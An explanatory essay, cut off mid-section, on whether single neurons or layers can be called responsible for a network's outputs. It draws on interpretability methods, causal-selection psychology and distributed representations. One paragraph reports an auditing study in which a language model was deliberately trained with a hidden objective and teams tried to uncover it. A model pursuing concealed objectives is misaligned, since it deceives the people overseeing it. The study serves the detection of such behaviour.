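# Can one neuron or layer be held responsible for what a neural network does?

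## What would it mean for one part of a network to be responsible?

An artificial neural network, such as a chatbot or an image classifier, is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small steps of arithmetic. Engineers choose the general plan of a network, but a training process sets its internal numbers, often billions of them, by adjusting them example after example until the outputs improve. Nobody writes down a reason for any of those numbers, so when a network refuses a request or misreads a scan, no line of code explains why. People who want an explanation often ask instead which neuron or layer did it. Researchers have had a similar hope, and a 2026 survey of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes the aim of finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and then redesigning them. Whether the request makes sense depends on what counts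 as a part and on what "responsible" means.

### The parts

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network, and it computes a single number, called its activation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, but the activation still changes with the input. A layer is one stage of processing, in which many neurons work side by side on the previous stage's output.

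Most language models use a design called the transformer, whose layers have two blocks each. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets its own vector (a list of numbers). The attention block contains several attention heads, which move information from some tokens' vectors to others. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) contains the neurons and works on each token's vector separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. A layer "reads from" the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and "writes to" it by adding a new vector.

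The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its coordinates a hundred to one. Their contributions therefore have to overlap. Networks may also store more concepts than they have neurons, a hypothesis called superposition.

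### One prediction, step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an imaginary two-layer transformer that needs only one attention head and one neuron to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". We can follow the arithmetic with some invented numbers and a residual stream that has three coordinates, which stand for "Nobel", "Peace" and "Prize".

1. The token "Peace" starts with the vector (0, 1, 0).
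2. In layer one, the attention head copies information from the previous token, "Nobel". It adds (1, 0, 0), and the stream becomes (1, 1, 0).
3. In layer two, the neuron adds the first two coordinates, subtracts 1, and turns any negative total into zero. Its activation is 1. It adds its own fixed vector, (0, 0, 4), multiplied by that activation, and the stream becomes (1, 1, 4).
4. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into one score for each candidate word. Suppose "Prize" gets the third coordinate as its score, while "talks" and "treaty" each get the second. The scores are 4, 1 and 1. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: about 91% for "Prize" and 4.5% for each of the others.

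Real models do the same thing on a larger scale. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes how such a vector makes particular words more or less likely. If one sets aside a rescaling step called normalisation, the stream after the last of L layers is

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\text{attention update}_\ell + \text{MLP update}_\ell).$$

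The neuron wrote the score for "Prize", but it depended on the attention head to do so. Without the head, the neuron's total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so it adds nothing and the probability of "Prize" falls to about 16%. Heimersheim and Nanda describe corresponding experiments, including activation patching, which replaces a part's activation with the value it had on another input. Patching in activations from random words breaks the prediction at the head, at the neuron and at the starting vector of either word. In the opposite direction, copying the neuron's normal activation into a run on random words is enough to bring "Prize" back, but copying the head's output alone is not. The neuron passes this harder test because its activation already contains the results of everything upstream of it, so naming the neuron alone would credit it with what the earlier parts contributed.

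Some current models complicate the picture of one shared vector. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few of many small MLP networks, called experts, for each token, so most of the model's neurons do not run on that token. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that the chosen experts still read from and write to the same stream. DeepSeek V4 replaces the single stream with four interacting ones, which learned matrices mix as they pass from layer to layer, as Sebastian Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*. The term "layer 30" can also be ambiguous, because some models run the same layer more than once. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, GLM-5.4, a model from November 2026, runs layers 27 to 54 twice for every token.

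### Four things "responsible" can mean

Suppose a chatbot refuses a harmful request, and someone says that layer 15 is responsible. This could mean at least four things.

*The layer carries the relevant information.* Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's activations. If a probe on layer 15 can predict refusals, that layer carries information about refusal. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that such a result justifies saying that refusal is readable from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. The network may not even use the information, just as a car runs equally well without its fuel gauge, however accurate the gauge is.

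*The output depends on the layer.* In this sense the layer is necessary, meaning the output changes without it. The usual test is ablation, which switches a part off by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. But a part can be necessary merely because it supports grammar, word order, or something else that every answer needs, and ablation alone doesn't show why the part is necessary.

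*The layer is enough for the output.* A part is sufficient if it keeps or produces the output when the other parts under test are removed or neutral. Patching the "Prize" neuron into a run on random words tested for sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other.

*Changing the layer controls the output.* An engineer might add a vector to the residual stream at layer 15 and find that how often the model refuses changes with the vector's size. For some purposes, that control is enough. But it doesn't show how the network arrives at refusals without the added vector, which may work through a shortcut that the network does not normally use.

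In real models, some of these claims can be true of a component while others are false. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for attention heads that matter for simple tasks such as adding and subtracting clock times. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching off a set of five heads made the right answer to time problems about 6.5 times less likely and did much less damage to other tasks. The selected heads also carried readable information about the task, and restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But the leading head did not work as a switch between operations. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, while using an activation from another prompt that, like the target, required subtraction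 raised it by 1.34. The head was carrying general context about the prompt. The full version of this last test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke does not conclude that no such switch exists elsewhere in the networks.

Specialists blur these distinctions too. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims about the internals of models in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad experiments, which seems fair, because "encodes" and "mediates" sound causal even when the only evidence comes from a probe.

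None of the four claims concerns responsibility in the sense that applies to people and companies. A neuron cannot owe a duty, answer for breaching it or pay compensation, as a person or company can. If one neuron turned out to be necessary for a bank's refusal of a loan, the bank would still have refused it, and who must answer for that is a legal question.

### Two toy networks

Necessity and sufficiency are easy to confuse in the abstract, but two very small networks show the difference clearly. Each has two neurons, a and b, and one output, y. On the input in question, both neurons have an activation of 1 and y is also 1 in each network. The networks differ only in how they combine the two neurons.

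| Network | Both on | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR network: y = min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND network: y = max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR network, removing a gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change, and the same is true of removing b. Each neuron is sufficient but not necessary. Someone who switched off one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, although switching off both takes the output to 0. In the AND network, removing a gives max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and removing b also gives 0. Here each neuron is necessary but not sufficient, and in the same test each would appear responsible for the entire output.

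In both networks, neurons a and b produce the output together, so neither is responsible on its own. More data would not help to choose between them, because swapping a and b leaves both formulas unchanged. For the same reason, any even-handed way of dividing the credit must give them equal shares.

The choice of ablation also matters. Suppose each neuron is on for half of all inputs, so its average activation is 0.5, and the investigator sets a to that average instead of zero. The OR network still outputs 1, but the AND network now outputs 0.5, so a appears half as important as before, though the network has not changed.

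Control is different again. When both neurons are on, turning a down switches off the AND network but leaves the OR network on. When both are off, turning a up to 1 switches on only the OR network. Turning a up to 2 switches on the AND network too, even with b at zero. If a never goes above 1 in ordinary use, setting it to 2 controls the output in a way that the network itself never does.

Philosophers have long called the OR pattern overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a simple "would it have happened anyway?" test counts neither throw as a cause. Mueller argues that experiments that remove one part of a network at a time will miss causes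 for the same reason.

It is less clear how often real networks look like this. Mueller concedes that parts with similar effects usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of parts that were fully redundant while all active. Researchers had already found related cases, in which a backup attention head takes over only after they disable the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backups compensate for about 70% of the loss, so disabling the main head still has a measurable effect but understates its importance.

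In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for both patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They sorted the connections between parts into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, whose inputs simply sum. They then cut one or two connections into the same receiving part. Cutting one connection of an OR gate changed the output little, while cutting one connection of an AND gate did about as much damage as cutting two. The OR result is partly built in, because the sorting relied on which connections showed an effect when disturbed. The kinds of parts the gates joined are more telling. OR gates almost always linked parts that did the same job, while AND gates typically linked parts with different jobs. ADDER gates contributed the most to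 the output, which supports Mueller's concession that much of a real network lies between the two extremes shown in the toy networks.

### One decision or a general ability

A person who asks why a network did something may be asking about one output or about a skill. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces these questions to two strands of research, one on why a model made a particular decision and the other on how it solves a whole class of problems. The answers can conflict. When the OR network receives an input on which a is 1 and b is 0, a is both necessary and sufficient, so it is correct to name a single neuron for that decision. But suppose a test set has 100 inputs, with both neurons on for 99 of them and only a on for the last. Ablating a changes one output in 100, so a report on the network's general ability would list a as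 almost irrelevant, even though it was the only active neuron behind the hundredth decision.

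## Why do people want a single cause, and does being given one help them?

A forest fire needs oxygen, dry wood and a spark, but people explaining the fire usually mention only the spark. Philosophers use the term causal selection for this habit of naming one or two of the many conditions an event depends on as its causes. A rejected loan applicant, who may have a legal right to reasons, does the same by asking which neuron caused the refusal, when thousands contributed to it.

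### The pull of the unusual

John Stuart Mill thought the habit of picking out one cause had no philosophical justification, because the real cause is the whole set of conditions. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) quote Mill and two later philosophers with similar views. Hitchcock and Knobe agree that every condition matters to someone who wants to predict what would happen if things changed, but they argue that people also need to know which change to make. For example, a student who fails a test would have avoided the bad grade if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if the student had drunk less the night before. Both statements may be true, but only the second helps the student decide what to do differently.

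In their account, people look for something abnormal and ask what would have happened if it had been normal. "Abnormal" can mean rare, against a rule, or out of line with how a thing is supposed to work. One of their examples is a university department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk and professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left. The receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one, but people agreed more strongly that the professor caused the problem. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement averaged 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

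Hitchcock and Knobe also tried a case with nobody to blame, in case people were just blaming the professor. A machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. In a survey of 3,422 people, average agreement that the wire was the cause was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black wire. The 327 philosophers in the survey showed the same pattern. The machine works like the toy AND network, with wires in place of neurons. Both wires were needed for the short circuit, but people still favoured one as the cause.

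Hitchcock and Knobe think this is sensible. Moving the red wire restores the machine to its design, and an electrician can do that without understanding how the machine works. Moving the black wire would also stop the short circuit, but it might break something else. But this argument depends on a design, and a trained network has no plan that gives each neuron a job. An investigator who calls a neuron's activation abnormal may therefore only mean that it is rare.

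How rarity affects people's judgements depends on how the causes combine. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, analysed answers from 426 people about stories in which Billy and Suzy each did something, such as enter a room with a motion detector. In some versions the detector needed two people to set it off, and in others one was enough. Billy either followed the rules or broke them. These are the average ratings, again from 1 to 7, for the statement that Billy caused the outcome:

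| | Billy broke a rule | Billy followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome needed both people | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Either person was enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |

A second experiment, with 370 people, used unlikely events instead of broken rules and found the same reversal. The bottom row is hard to explain by blame, because people saw Billy as less of a cause when he did something wrong.

Icard and colleagues explain both rows with one formula. They suggest that people imagine a cause as absent in some cases and present in others, in proportion to how normal each is. When people imagine it absent, they check whether the outcome would still have happened. When they imagine it present, they check whether it would have been enough to produce the outcome.

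$$\text{strength}(C) = P(C \text{ absent}) \times \text{necessity} + P(C \text{ present}) \times \text{sufficiency}$$

We can apply this to neuron a in the toy networks, on an input where both neurons are on, supposing that b is on for half of all inputs. In the AND network, a has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.5, because it is enough only when b is also on. If a is on for 10% of inputs, its strength is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If it is on for 90% of inputs, its strength falls to 0.55. In the OR network, its necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1, so the same change raises its strength from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who trusts this intuition will therefore judge a differently when it is on more often, even though its weights and its effect on this output are the same. People's ratings fit the formula, but the experiments did not test whether people imagine cases in this way.

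What seems abnormal also depends on what someone compares the case with. Germund Hesslow argued in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) that people compare the case with another and pick out a condition that differs between them. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of social science for AI researchers, likewise concludes that everyday explanations are selective and answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?" If an applicant asks why the bank refused her and not her neighbour, the answer may be her income. If she asks why it refused her instead of passing her case to staff, the answer may be a threshold in the software. Schweder also argues that the choice of cause depends on the question and on what the person asking and the person answering already believe. Activation patching involves a similar choice of comparison, since patching from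 a different input may single out a different part of the network.

Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, makes the choice of causes depend less on who is asking, proposing that a trade-off between abstraction (leaving out detail) and stability (still holding when circumstances vary) can settle which causes to name. In the OR network, that standard would seem to favour "at least one of the two neurons was on", which is short and true of every input that produces a 1, but does not name a particular neuron. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the audience a central role again and derives the effects of norms on causal judgement from what explanations communicate. For someone asking about a network, it seems safest to settle the comparison first, because even a principled rule for choosing causes can't be applied until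 it is clear what is being explained.

### One disease or two

People also like explanations with few causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, a second caused only the soreness, and a third caused only the spots. Asked to pick the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students chose the single disease. This could be good reasoning, because if the three diseases are equally common, an alien is more likely to have the first than to have both of the others.

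In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how common each disease was. In the most extreme version, 50 of the 750 aliens had the single disease, 610 had the second and 620 had the third. If the diseases are independent, the chance of having the first is 50/750, or about 7%, and the chance of having both of the others is (610/750) × (620/750), or about 67%. Having the two diseases was therefore about ten times as likely, yet over a third of the students who saw these numbers still chose the single disease. Fewer students chose it as it became less likely, so they did take the numbers into account, but as a group they behaved as if it had started with a four-to-one advantage. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, because 69% correctly solved a problem that needed the same kind of calculation, and solving it made little difference to their choice.

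Choosing the simple explanation may also have distorted what the students remembered. In a third experiment, 108 students watched slides of aliens with and without each disease, chose an explanation, and then estimated how common the diseases were. Where two diseases were twice as likely as one, students who chose the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose two estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Lombrozo argues that the choice caused the overestimate and not the reverse, because the error appeared only where the simple explanation was unlikely, and only for the disease it named. If the same thing happens with networks, a reader who accepts that one neuron caused an output may overestimate how often that neuron matters.

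The bias was much weaker when students didn't have to work out for themselves how often the diseases occurred together. In a fourth experiment, Lombrozo told one group how many aliens had each pair of diseases. In that group, 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of students who had seen the same rates without the pairs. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one helped less, and 46% still chose one disease. Researchers reporting on a network could help readers in a similar way by stating what happens when two neurons are off together, as well as when each is off alone.

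Researchers have found that people care about how many causes in an explanation are themselves unexplained. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* gives the example of Chris, who is exhausted and losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome would be one cause, while insomnia and a poor appetite would be two. If stress produced both the insomnia and the poor appetite, there would be three causes, but only the stress would be unexplained. By this measure, naming a neuron may simplify less than it seems to, because the input and earlier parts of the network determine the neuron's activation.

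People sometimes prefer more complex explanations. When American adults rated 24 answers to everyday questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", they gave higher ratings to answers with more independent causes. A follow-up with 90 people used six questions, each with two rival explanations and a third version that joined them. Most participants gave the joined versions higher ratings on average. But participants in these studies were rating explanations, not working out which causes were present, and they may have assumed everything they read was true. One explanation attributed China's population growth partly to people living longer, although the death rate had risen slightly over the period in question.

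Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They asked people questions about elves, two symptoms and the diseases that might cause them, with answers on a scale from −5 (favouring one disease) to 5 (favouring two). People thought that a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease than two (average −2.19), but that an elf with two diseases was more likely than an elf with one to develop both symptoms (average 1.41). So people seem to treat a simpler explanation as more likely before considering the evidence, and a more complex one as a better fit to the evidence.

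When the researchers asked directly for the best explanation, people still preferred simpler ones overall. The preference was strongest for physical systems (−2.76), weaker for artifacts such as robots and clocks (−2.32), and weakest for social systems (−1.81). Those figures come from stories in which each cause always had its effect, and the preference was weaker in all three areas when causes only usually had their effects. Johnson and colleagues did not ask about neural networks, but a network is an artifact that works by fixed arithmetic, so people may expect simpler explanations of it than of a committee.

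People's preference for simple explanations may also depend on the case. Lim and Oppenheimer, in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event. Liquin and Lombrozo asked 544 adults to compare a simple explanation with a complex one. The adults favored the simple one most strongly when the causes had to account for two separate effects, but they favored the complex one when there was one effect and either of two causes would have been enough. This second case is the OR pattern, where naming a single neuron is most misleading, so readers may accept a fuller answer in the cases that need one.

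### The appeal of smaller parts

An answer that names a neuron also appeals to people because it offers a lower-level explanation. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings with good or bad explanations, some with irrelevant information about the brain added. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *If it sounds like neuroscience it must be true*, people without training could tell sound reasoning from circular reasoning when the brain wasn't mentioned, but the irrelevant information made bad explanations seem far more believable and good ones slightly more so. Of the laypeople, students on a neuroscience course and experts in the study, only the experts resisted the effect.

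Another well-known claim, that pictures of the brain are especially persuasive, has little support. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the effect failed to replicate, and *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (Farah and Hook, 2013) found little evidence for it. There is better evidence for the effect of words. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) lists several studies that found it without using pictures.

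The extra sentences in the original experiment may simply have hidden the circular reasoning, a possible flaw that The Psychologist also points out. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) made this less likely by putting the irrelevant information after the explanation. In four experiments with 385 students, they found that neuroscience still raised the ratings of both good and circular explanations, and that brain scans did not raise them further. Neuroscience also raised ratings more than irrelevant material from prestigious sciences such as physics, so prestige alone does not account for the effect.

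Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, asked whether neuroscience is special. In their 2016 article, *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, they reported a similar effect in several sciences whenever an explanation mentioned smaller components or more basic processes, even irrelevant ones. This is compatible with the earlier result, because neuroscience is the level directly below psychology, while physics is much further down. The participants did not read about artificial neurons, but the finding probably applies to explanations that mention them. "The chatbot refused because its refusal neuron was active" is close to circular unless we can also say what made the neuron active, and the technical detail may make the circularity harder to notice.

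### When looking for one part makes sense

People have good practical reasons to look for a single part. A mechanic who traces a breakdown to the fuel pump can replace the pump, test it separately and install a gauge to warn of another failure. If a chatbot's mistaken refusals came from one neuron, engineers could change its weights, test it on thousands of inputs and record its activation while the chatbot was in use. Even if they knew only roughly where the cause was, they would have less of the network to search.

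Whether this works depends on how strongly the parts affect one another. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within each group of parts are strong and the links between groups are weak. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat spreads quickly between cubicles in the same room and slowly between rooms. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, one can ignore the other rooms. Over a longer period, one needs only their average temperatures.

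A transformer may not be like this building, because all its layers share the residual stream and ordinary training rewards good outputs whether or not the parts stay separate. Some groups of parts may still be fairly independent, but researchers have to test this by experiment.

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe that kind of search in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Scientists often divide what a system does into separate jobs and then look for the part that does each one. One example is fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice from crushed yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells, and he credited a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Later biochemists discovered that fermentation takes a series of reactions with different enzymes, but the idea of zymase had given researchers something specific to analyse. Bechtel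 and Richardson also describe systems whose parts interact too much for this strategy to work. A claim that one layer is responsible for a behaviour can be useful in the way zymase was, as long as people treat it as a first guess.

### Do explanations improve people's judgement?

A satisfying explanation doesn't necessarily help people judge a model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), in experiments where 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some people could see how much weight it gave each fact. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its estimates. But they were no better at following the model when that would have helped, and people who could see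 either model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. These models were weighted sums with no neurons, so the experiments tested only explanations in terms of inputs.

Professionals can have trouble too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur, Harsha Nori and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about tools that chart how much each input contributed to a prediction. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. This study also covered only explanations based on inputs.

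With chatbots, the explanation is often more text from the same model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. People relied more on the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, when it added supporting details. They relied less on wrong answers when it gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. None of these explanations named an internal part of the model or showed which inputs mattered.

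Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of parts of an image classifier in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. The parts were feature maps, which are groups of hidden units that apply the same weights at different places in an image. For each feature map, people saw examples that activated it strongly or weakly, and then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images designed to activate the feature map, compared with 50% for random guessing. So people can learn something about one part from examples, although a neuron may look simpler than it is when the examples are all extreme. The participants did not have to judge whether the classifier itself was right.

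*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, comes closer to testing judgement of a whole model. The researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Some of the internal evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using a few items from a large learned dictionary, so the teams were not simply naming neurons. They also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so it is hard to say how much the internal evidence contributed. A more direct test would give two groups of people the same information, tell only one group which internal part was involved, and compare how often each group caught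 the model's mistakes.

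## How can a network hold more concepts than it has neurons?

The simplest way to store concepts in a network is to give each concept its own neuron. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and contrasts it with a distributed representation, in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. In a distributed representation, there may be no single neuron responsible for a given concept.

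### What a distributed code gains

Representing concepts as patterns across neurons increases capacity. In a local code, where each neuron stands for one concept, ten neurons that can each be on or off can represent ten concepts. The same ten neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, and each pattern could stand for a concept. But the neurons can hold only one pattern at a time, and blending two patterns may produce a third that means something else.

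Hinton and colleagues worked out how much sharing a network can tolerate. They imagined a network that converts the spelling of a word into its meaning, where a meaning is a set of elements (being an animal could be one). Each unit in the middle layer turns on for a whole set of words and supports every element that occurs in any of their meanings. An element turns on only if all the active middle units support it. The right elements always pass this test, but a wrong one can pass by chance, with probability

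$$f = \left[1 - (1-p)^{\,w-1}\right]^{u}.$$

Here u is the number of middle units that each word turns on, w is the number of words that share each unit, and p is the fraction of words whose meaning contains the element. If u is 10 and w is 40, there are four times as many words as middle units. The element then turns on wrongly about 13 times in a million if p is 1%, but 99.8% of the time if p is 20%. So the words can outnumber the units only if each element of meaning is rare.

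The same condition applies when units encode a position. If each unit covers a large circle that overlaps many others, the combination of active units locates a single dot more accurately than units covering small, separate zones would. When several dots are close together, the combination becomes ambiguous.

A distributed code also helps a network generalise. Learning that chimpanzees like onions changes the weights on all the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network also becomes more likely to output that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans don't, training corrects the weights on the units that all apes share, and the association with onions remains on the units specific to chimpanzees. In a local code, changing the chimpanzee neuron's weights would not change the gorilla neuron's weights.

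Distributed codes also tolerate damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter words to random meanings through 20 middle units, until it was right 99.9% of the time. In 10,000 tests with one middle unit removed, the network failed 140 times, and the errors were typically spread over several words. If each word had its own unit, removing one would have erased that word and left the others intact. In 83 of the 140 failures, the network produced the exact meaning of a different word.

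In another test, they added noise to the network's weights, which cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained it on most of the words. The network also got much better at the words they had left out. Those words were unrelated to the ones used in retraining, so the improvement must have come from the weights that both sets shared.

### What it costs the reader

These advantages make the network harder to interpret. Someone who removed one middle unit from the word network would find it only slightly responsible for each of several words. Hinton and colleagues accept that nobody can point to the place where such a network stores a particular item. They add that a local code gives the theorist a convenient "handle" for each concept. But they warn that even in a network wired by hand, a feeling of understanding can be an illusion if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern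 of connections.

In *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky describes how training determines what a network's hidden units compute, without anyone specifying their values. He also notes that when such a system fails, one cannot in general trace the failure to a particular component.

### If every weight stores every belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, turned this difficulty into a philosophical argument. They start from how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed and the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, as in the toy OR network. People still assume there is a fact about which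 belief Clouseau used, or whether he used both. On this view, beliefs are separate states, and one can contribute to a conclusion while another doesn't.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that doesn't seem to have separate states of this kind. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output. They trained it on 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Many weights contribute to each answer, and each weight helps to store many sentences. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not among the 16. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that, for a network like this, it makes no sense to ask which stored sentence produced that answer.

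They trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no separate piece of the second one held the extra sentence. They concluded that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs as common sense conceives them do not exist, but they did not argue that it does.

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan calls this the most widely debated argument of its kind. Some critics reply that a network's activation pattern for "Dogs have fur" could count as its belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people keep beliefs for years without using them, while the pattern exists only when the network is processing the sentence. Critics then suggest that the belief is the network's tendency to produce the pattern. This tendency does last, but the same weights underlie all such tendencies, so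 it is unclear how one could be active while another is inactive. Other philosophers deny the argument's starting point, that everyday talk about beliefs makes claims about how the brain stores them.

The reply to Ramsey and colleagues that matters most for the study of neural networks is that a network may contain separate items that are hard to see. If a computer scatters the parts of a sentence across its memory, someone who knows the addresses can still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics need to show that one is likely, which makes the dispute partly empirical.

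Even if a network has no hidden code, researchers can test one version of the question "which belief caused this?" They could retrain the network with a sentence removed from its training data and see whether a given answer changes. This would show whether learning the sentence mattered, but not where the network stored it.

### Five concepts in two neurons

Superposition is a hypothesis about what a hidden code could look like. It says that each concept has its own direction, a fixed combination of neurons, and that there are more of these directions than neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training can produce such a code. Their small networks squeeze a list of concept values x into fewer hidden units and then try to recover the list:

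$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Each column of W is one concept's direction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of constants. Training penalises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important concepts.

In this example, two hidden neurons represent five concepts with invented names. Each concept has its own direction, and the directions are spaced 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. The last column gives each direction's overlap with "Paris", which we get by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results.

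| Concept | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Overlap with "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| music | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| rain | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 |
| chess | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
| tax | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 |

Suppose only "Paris" is present. The neurons' activations are then 1 and 0, and the last column shows the five recovered scores. The scores for the other four concepts should be zero. ReLU sets the two scores of −0.81 to zero, and if b first subtracts 0.31 from every score, the two scores of 0.31 become zero too. The subtraction also lowers the score for "Paris" to 0.69, but making all the directions about 1.2 times as long, with a slightly larger subtraction, brings it back to 1. Two neurons can therefore store any one of the five concepts without error, as long as each concept is either fully present or absent.

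The network can make mistakes when two concepts are present at once. "Paris" and "music" are neighbours on the pentagon, and the network recovers both correctly. But "Paris" and "rain" nearly cancel, giving activations of 0.19 and 0.59. "Paris" and "rain" then score only 0.19 each, while "music", which lies between them, scores 0.62. The subtraction removes "Paris" and "rain" and leaves only "music", which was not present.

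Half of the possible pairs fail like this, so the code is useful only if concepts rarely appear together. If each concept independently appears in half of all inputs, 81% of inputs contain two or more concepts. That falls to 8% if each appears in 10% of inputs, and to about 0.1% if each appears in 1%.

The threshold matters as much as rarity. When one concept is fully present, Elhage and colleagues' error has two parts:

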